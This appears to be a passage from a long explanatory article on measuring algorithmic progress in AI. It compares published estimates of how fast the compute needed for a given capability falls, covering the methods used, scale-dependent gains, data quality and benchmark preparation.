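Perfect scores cause a further difficulty because the new Bayesian method uses a beta distribution, which doesn't allow scores of exactly 0 or 100%. Epoch AI therefore changes a score of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. The formula for the beta distribution includes the logarithm of the distance from 100%, so changing a perfect score to 99.99% instead would give a different estimate of capability, even though the model's answers were the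 same.

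## Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

The multipliers from the capability index depend on an estimated slope. Researchers can avoid estimating one by choosing a score and tracking the least compute used to train any model that has reached it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in a year, the annual compute multiplier is 10.

Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score means drawing a horizontal line at that score on a capability–compute plot and measuring the distance along it between the older and newer curves. Researchers don't have to fit either curve, because they can read each crossing point from a model that achieved the score. Unless the curves are parallel, the resulting compute multiplier depends on the score chosen.

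This method works only if someone has trained a model that scores close to the chosen score. Released models seldom match it exactly, and the first to pass it may score well above it. That model probably used more compute than the chosen score required, which makes the later fall in compute look faster than it was.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training the models themselves. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. They trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match that accuracy.

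EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same score. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. At this rate, the required compute halves every 16 months, so efficiency rises about 1.7× a year. At the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

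The figure of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the images but was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped training then, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. This often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, with little effect on their final accuracy.

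The rate was almost the same at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, where the required compute halved every 17 months. Translation improved much faster, with the required compute halving every six months. The Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* also reports an eightfold saving in one year for the game of Go, but that result came from a single research group over a short period.

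Measuring progress at a fixed score leaves out the advances that first made that score possible. The count starts with AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an older game-playing method, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They therefore think the factor of 44 may greatly understate the progress in image classification.

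### Higher scores give faster rates

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the choice of score can greatly change the estimated rate of progress, although the similar results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 had suggested it might not matter much. They estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet, now counting only a network's first guess, halved every 7.7 months (about 3× a year). For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000× a year).

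A ceiling on the older models' accuracy can produce such a difference. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own equation, accuracy is the product of two sigmoids, one in compute and one in the number of training images:

accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

Both quantities are linear in logarithms and rise over time as methods improve. Because neither sigmoid can exceed 1, the data term limits the accuracy achievable by adding compute. With the published coefficients, a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images could not exceed about 86% accuracy, however much compute it used. There is therefore no compute multiplier for a target of 88% unless the older network also gets more data.

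Fitting this equation to all the networks gives one rate for every score, with the compute needed halving about every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25). Erdil and Besiroglu think Hernandez and Brown got 16 months partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the fit as averaging over different scores. The fit needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

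### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

Their equation relates a model's loss to its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D and its publication date t, in years:

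loss = A / (N × e^(p×t))^α + B / (D × e^(d×t))^β

The exponents α and β measure how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates p and d measure how quickly better methods increase the value of each parameter and each token. The fit estimates α and β from models of different sizes from the same period, and p and d from the remaining improvement between earlier and later models. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate p + d and doubles every ln 2/(p + d) years. A doubling time of eight months means p + d is about 1.04 per year.

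Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across all versions was 7.5 months. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted about as well as the preferred one, so it's unclear from the data whether the curves shifted in parallel or became steeper.

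The uncertainty also grew between versions of the paper. An early version gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version, which uses updated data, gives about 2 to 22 months, or between 64× and 1.5× a year. Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute, but no comparison in the dataset shows a reduction of even 10,000-fold. Such a large reduction would be hard to observe because few early researchers trained models with enough compute for the comparison.

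The selection bias that Whitfill describes applies to this equation, which assumes that all developers had equally good methods on a given date. If the equation overstates the rate of progress ninefold, as Whitfill first estimated, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the annual multiplier would be 1.12.

That correction relies on the gap between the study's β and the much larger value from controlled experiments. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. If they are right, much less correction is needed. But Anson Ho, who led the study, later called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a review for Epoch AI.

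### An estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Tracking models released since 2023 gives much higher rates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

The analysis sets a threshold every five points on the index. For each threshold, it selects the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a straight line to their log compute over time. The slope gives the annual reduction in compute. The table shows six of the 12 thresholds that have a slope.

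| Index score reached | Models that set a new minimum | Period | Annual reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |

The median of all 12 is 16× a year. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×. The weights are subjective, and scores of 50 and above, where there are few models, get no weight. The average depends heavily on the result at 45, without which it would fall to 25×.

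These rates are volatile when measured over short periods, because annualizing them compounds small differences between models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. That rate is implausible for improvements in methods, and the more likely explanation is that Grok 4 used compute inefficiently.

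A critic made the same objection to the main estimate. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Llama was the first model in the data to reach a score of 25, and Grok 3 was the first to reach 45. A later model from a more efficient developer appears to show rapid progress, even if that developer's methods have hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same threshold with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate.

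Removing both models lowers the weighted average from 57× to 44× and leaves the median at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models don't explain most of the result, but still considered the method unreliable because the estimates vary so widely between thresholds. Missing models are also a problem. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, possibly with less compute, but the analysis had no compute estimate for it.

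Comparing models from the same company avoids differences between developers. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of reduction equal to about 40× per year. The comparison leaves out the extra compute the newer model uses to reason before answering. However, the two base models performed about equally well, so reasoning can't explain the whole reduction in training compute.

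MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was a 20× reduction, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic expected about 13× on the same measure. They therefore disagreed less about the likely rate than about how much the analysis had contributed to MIRI's estimate.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI estimates the rate of catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the increase in the strongest models' capability that comes from better methods. It can be expressed as the compute that older methods would have needed to match the best new model. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute this way, by imagining the methods of 2012 scaled up until they reached the abilities of 2018.

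Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 7.5 million. They multiplied the 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs by 25, the factor by which the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen by 2018. This applies an efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's accuracy to the most capable models, which is correct only if the gain is the same at every level of capability.

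Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers have a finished model to learn from. Suppose a company trains a leading model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to distil it into a small one that performs almost as well. The compute needed for that capability has fallen nearly tenfold, but the company can't use distillation to surpass its leading model. Followers also know that the capability is achievable, and often know something about how the leader achieved it.

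Frontier progress could instead be faster if newer methods make the curve steeper, since the gap between the older and newer curves would then be widest at the top. Measuring the gap there requires extrapolating the older curve, which again requires estimating a slope.

The catch-up rate determines how soon a developer with a small budget can reproduce a capability that once required a very large budget, while the rate of frontier progress determines how far the leading companies could advance if their compute stopped growing.

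### Why the published rates differ

Epoch AI's review (2026), *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects the main estimates for language models. They range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their margins of error. The next table adds the two studies of image classification and converts halving times to annual multipliers.

| Study | Measure of capability | Approach | Annual multiplier |
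|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Fixed score | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | Equation with date | 2.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | Equation with date | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | Slope within model families | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | Fixed capability | 10 |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis index | Fixed score | 16 or 57 |

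The two rows for the capability index use the same dataset, so the difference between them shows the effect of method. When Ho and colleagues followed models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, they found rates between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They use this only as a check, as they do with their comparisons at fixed compute.

Part of the gap between 2.8× and the higher figures arises because the estimates measure different things. The 2024 study covers only initial training and measures how well models predict text, while the two indices also include gains from post-training and reasoning. The Artificial Analysis index probably widens the gap because it heavily weights recent benchmarks, including ones that test the use of software tools. Few developers trained for such tasks in 2023, so older models score poorly on them and newer models can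 match those scores with little compute. Another difference is that Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main analysis, while MIRI includes them because followers do learn from existing models.

The result also depends on which models are included. MIRI's median rate is 13× with only the most reliable compute estimates, 16× with the next grade added, and 70× with every available estimate. Searching for the model with the least compute tends to turn up errors in the data. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200× because the database understated the compute of a couple of models.

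The higher rates come from more recent models, but they don't establish that progress has sped up. The studies of different periods also used different measures of capability, and Ho and colleagues got 6× from many of the same recent models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimates only about 3.5× a year. To detect an acceleration, researchers would need to apply the same method and measure to both periods.

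Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three rates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One comes from the 2024 study, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The last is based on the falling price of running open models, which doesn't measure training compute.

Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives a rough check that needs neither a large dataset nor a search for record-setting models. The two used about the same training compute, so Epoch AI can convert the difference in their MMLU scores into a multiplier, using the relationship between compute and MMLU among OpenAI's models that don't reason before answering. The multiplier is 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over the roughly five years between the models. The range is wide because the conversion depends heavily on the slope of the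 relationship between compute and MMLU. Part of the score difference may also come from gpt-oss-20b's ability to reason.

Anson Ho's best guess in the review is that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, and is based on judgement rather than a model. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency. Ho doubts changes in architecture and training algorithms could explain a gain that large, and suspects that much of it came from better data and a few methods whose benefits grow with scale.

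## Training experiments on whether curves shift, steepen or gain a higher ceiling

Released models differ in too many ways for their scores alone to show why one generation's curve lies to the left of another's. Researchers who train their own models can change one part of the training process, keep the rest the same and see whether the curve shifts, steepens or levels off at a higher score. Their training runs are tiny compared with those at the frontier, but they offer the most direct test of Anson Ho's suspicion that much of the measured progress comes from better data and a few methods whose benefits grow with scale.

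### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, which swap one component of a model for an older version to measure how much the newer one contributes. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, tuned the learning rate for each version of the model, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | What it does | Change | Compute multiplier |
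|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | From after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Decides how to update the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms values within each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the step size during training | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

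If these gains were independent, the combined gain would equal their product. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "retro" Transformer with older versions of the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate efficiency gains from retro to modern is 3.55×, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×.

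A likely reason is that the parts of a modern model are suited to one another, so an old part hurts performance more there than it did in older models. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the measured gains come from curves fitted to many training runs, and individual runs give different figures, 2.7× and 5.9×. Both are still below the products, so multiplying the published gains of separate inventions will probably overestimate their combined effect.

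### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

The ablations don't show whether a gain would be larger in a bigger training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look directly at every earlier token in its context. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted the curve

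loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the unpredictability in the text, which no model can remove. The exponent α measures how quickly the remaining, removable loss falls as compute grows, so it is comparable to the slope of a benchmark curve. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the removable loss by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a modern Transformer.

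Because the curves diverge, the compute multiplier depends on the loss at which it is measured. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The switch to Transformers made the curve steeper, while later changes to the Transformer mostly shifted it slightly. Replacing SGD with AdamW also had little effect on the slope.

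The 29-fold gap probably already involves some extrapolation. By the standard formula, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the published LSTM curve doesn't reach the lower loss until nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### Parameters and training text

The effect of a change can also depend on scale even when the change doesn't alter the network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the number of parameters.

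In the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a budget of 10²² FLOP corresponds to about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule, and about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The two rules nearly agree at the scale of Kaplan's experiments and diverge beyond it. Switching to the Chinchilla rule is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

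These multipliers come from a calculation, not new training runs. The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers followed one rule and then the other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows which rule developers followed for many of the models.

### From small runs to 2023 levels of compute

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical large training run in 2023, and multiplied together the gains from each change. They therefore measured each change's share of the total in logarithms.

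| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of the total. "Other changes" combines the gain from replacing the retro Transformer with the modern one and a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies. The total equals about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times as large. Better data, better tokenisers or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

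The same inventions help much less at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× that Moore's law would provide in ten years. A university group with a few chips would therefore have gained far less from a decade of algorithmic research than a company with a large data centre.

The weak point is that the conclusion requires extending the LSTM curve to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. The fits are very close within the range of the data, with an R² of at least 0.98, but over such a long extrapolation the total is very sensitive to errors in the slopes, as shown earlier. Epoch AI objects that the scale-dependence might itself depend on scale, so a pattern found at 10¹⁷ FLOP might not continue to 10²².

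The LSTM curve is also less certain than the Transformer curve because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make LSTMs improve faster with compute. Similarly, SGD seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. But the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably makes LSTMs look better than they would on longer sequences, because they have to fit all earlier tokens into one running summary.

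Some outside evidence supports a steeper Transformer curve. At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolated advantage over LSTMs is about 77×, close to the 60× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to the Transformer. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers gain more from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in slope by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the total on a log scale. That conclusion is therefore much safer than the figure of 3,360×.

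A larger LSTM run of 10²⁰ FLOP would be a useful test because it would cut the extrapolation from five powers of ten to about two. That much compute takes about 80 hours on one H100 chip at 35% of its peak speed. An LSTM would take longer because it has to process tokens in order, and finding good settings would require many runs.

The list of scale-dependent changes may also be incomplete. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ considerably, but both suggest that a fixed factor of 2 is too low. By contrast, filtering the training data seems to help less as compute grows, based on another study Forethought cites, which found that using all the data eventually becomes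 better.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues also show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all follow the same recipe, with training compute growing each year at its historical pace. The models' compute multiplier grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is LSTMs, but stays at 2 when the baseline is ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress in the second case is zero.

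The 63% figure describes how fast an abandoned method would have fallen behind and is not a forecast of how much next year's models will gain from new ideas.

### Better text and better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments don't measure improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the model recipe and the data. They chose a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained different combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

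Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so the models were compared by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7.

As in the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but using the newest text and the newest recipe together improved efficiency by only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. In a grid of 49 combinations, a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. That result is in benchmark points, which don't translate directly into compute multipliers, and it rests on one run per combination.

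The annual gain of 1.57× is low compared with estimates from released models. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to benefit from some newer methods, including ones that keep very large training runs stable. Such methods may barely shift the curve at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a developer might be unable to train at 10²⁵ FLOP without them. The factor of 3.7 could therefore understate the benefit of better recipes for large models. Careful data filtering, however, may matter less at the frontier, because a large model can absorb much more poor text than a small one. The factor of 12.0 could therefore overstate the benefit of better data for large models.

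The choice of benchmarks can also affect how training collections rank. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that this material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The same collections might rank differently on a programming test.

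### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning run can continue until performance almost stops rising, so it can also show whether a method raises the ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It fitted the sigmoid given earlier to each run's pass rate, the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem. The sigmoid's floor is the pass rate at the start of the run, and B sets its steepness. The final recipe, ScaleRL, has a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. According to the curve, the model makes half of its total gain by the midpoint, 79% by twice that compute and 99% by ten times.

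The next table shows how the curve moved when they changed ScaleRL's main settings.

| Version of ScaleRL | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of one another, so the researchers treat differences of up to 2 points as noise. All three changes raise the ceiling by more than that. They also delay the midpoint, so in a short experiment the standard version would have looked better than longer answers or larger batches.

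The researchers tested many smaller choices on an earlier, simpler recipe. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The program that writes answers and the program that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision reduces this difference. A different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling considerably. Most other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

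But a method that raises the ceiling in one recipe can merely speed up learning in another. When the researchers started from ScaleRL and reverted one choice at a time, every version ended within about 2 points of the same ceiling, including the ones without the extra precision or the new loss function. The versions differed mainly in efficiency. For example, with the ceiling held equal, reverting the loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

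The choice of horizontal axis also affects what counts as an improvement. One of the largest efficiency gains came from reducing idle time by running the chips that generate answers at the same time as the chips that update the model. This moves the curve to the left when compute is measured in GPU-hours, but much of the gain would disappear if it were measured in FLOP, because idle chips perform no operations.

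### How far an early fit can see

The researchers tested their curves by fitting them to the first part of a run and predicting the rest. In many of the smaller runs, they used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 8,000, and in the largest, they used the first 50,000 to predict the next 50,000. The predictions were close for stable recipes.

These tests were easier than the amounts of compute suggest, because the runs were already well past their midpoints. According to the published curves, the standard run had made about 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000. The largest run had made 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000. The fits predicted the end of a levelling-off that had already begun, so they don't show that a researcher could find the ceiling from data that end before the midpoint.

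The success also applies only to recipes that remain stable. One well-known method broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of its answers exceeded the length limit, and a smooth curve can't predict such a failure.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), other researchers fit the same curve to a model learning to prove theorems, measuring the cumulative share of training problems it has solved. When they randomly dropped half of the data points, the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1%, so they treat smaller differences with caution. They use the ceiling only alongside long runs because nobody can observe its true value. Dropping points at random mostly tests whether the fit is sensitive to noise, and it doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape beyond the data.

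Cheng and colleagues put the curve's shape to a harder test by tracking models' performance on subjects outside their training data. When they continued training beyond the range used for fitting, the predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for programming and planning. A sigmoid and a straight line fitted their early data almost equally well, and they offer a theoretical explanation: in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, both approximate the true curve over a limited range of compute.

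A higher pass rate also doesn't mean that a model can solve more kinds of problems. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems at least once in 1,024, so the curves for single and many attempts moved in opposite directions. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51% after training.

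### More pretraining makes reinforcement learning pay better

How much reinforcement learning improves a model also depends on the model's initial training, or pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied this with chess, where the researchers could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models on human games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve puzzles, testing 36 combinations of the two stages.

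Most of their runs ended long before the curve levelled off, so they couldn't estimate a ceiling reliably. Instead, they fitted a straight line in log compute, whose slope is the gain in score from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The line was steeper for models pretrained on more games (the slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens). Model size had less effect on the slope. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained on mathematical text, using versions trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

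More pretraining therefore gives a model a higher starting point and makes the same reinforcement learning more effective. The relationship holds only if the test has enough hard problems. On easy puzzles, the strongest models approached the maximum score, and their measured slopes fell.

### Older methods at larger scale

Steeper curves can bias studies of released models. Suppose developers switch once to a training recipe with a steeper curve and afterwards only add compute. A regression with one slope for all years will underestimate how much the later models gain from compute. Since those models are also newer, the difference may appear as an effect of release date, which researchers then interpret as steady improvement in methods. The estimated slope could instead rise, leading researchers to attribute too much of the gain to compute. Compute and release date rise together, so it may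 be impossible to tell from the data which error occurred.

The risk is greatest for studies that go back to 2012, because they include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63% annual growth, which on a log scale is nearly half of the 2.8× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate. If the LSTM curve continues as far as Gundlach and colleagues extend it, a large part of the 2.8× estimate could reflect one invention and the growth in compute that followed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar argument and guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

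The switch to Transformers is less of a problem for studies of recent models, because nearly all of those models are Transformers. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in slope between release periods, which fits the nearly equal slopes of the retro and modern Transformers. But other changes, such as better mixture-of-experts designs, could still have steepened the curves. The boundary for MATH Level 5 rose mostly at medium and high compute, which would fit such a change.

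Post-training could cause the same confusion. If the chess result also holds for large language models, applying last year's reinforcement learning to a model with more pretraining will produce a larger improvement than it did last year. Most studies of released models don't record how much compute went into reinforcement learning, and they would attribute the larger improvement to a better method, although only the pretraining had changed.

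Scale-dependence can't explain why a model beats its predecessor at the same compute, because an old method helps more only when someone trains a larger model with it. Epoch AI notes that models have improved over the past year even though training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely reason.

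## How much of the shift comes from data aimed at the test

Better training data can teach a model more about the world or just prepare it for the kind of question on the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that such preparation could explain nearly all the difference between older and newer models on two popular benchmarks.

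They call this preparation "training on the test task", which covers any use of knowledge about the tests to choose training data. They don't consider it cheating, and it differs from leakage, where the test questions themselves end up in the training text. Developers began describing such practices in late 2023. Qwen 1.5's pretraining included instruction data (example requests with good answers). The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of text by checking how trial models did on benchmarks.

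### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 using the regression

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + error

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the vertical gap between the generations at equal compute. The curve is flat at first, then rises in a straight line with slope α, which is the same for both generations. It has no ceiling but fits well, with R² above 0.9.

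The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The fine-tuning takes very little compute. Three passes through the mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute used to train Llama 2 7B.

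After fine-tuning, both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The older models caught up, often rising ten points or more from chance level, while the newer ones gained little.

If the lines are parallel and a tenfold increase in compute adds α points, a gap of θ points corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(θ/α). Suppose, for illustration, that α is 20 points on MMLU. A gap of 7.3 points then corresponds to a multiplier of 2.3. The newer models are about 11 months younger on average, so this would be roughly 2.5× a year, close to the 2.8× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from text prediction. With equal preparation, the gap would shrink to half a point and the multiplier to 1.06.

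### Recreating the gap

If test preparation caused the gap, preparing only some of the older models should produce a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger older models and compared them with the unprepared originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

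They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of two tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Prompts for these tests normally don't list the answer options. The evaluator checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice questions reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

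Conversely, when MMLU questions were asked without listed options, the gap between newer and older models fell below one point. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap. At a given amount of compute, the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

Test preparation also changes the shape of the curve. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions lowered that point to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 23 times less compute. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The flat lower part of a benchmark curve can therefore come from unfamiliarity with the format, even when larger models already know more than smaller ones.

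### What the causal reading assumes

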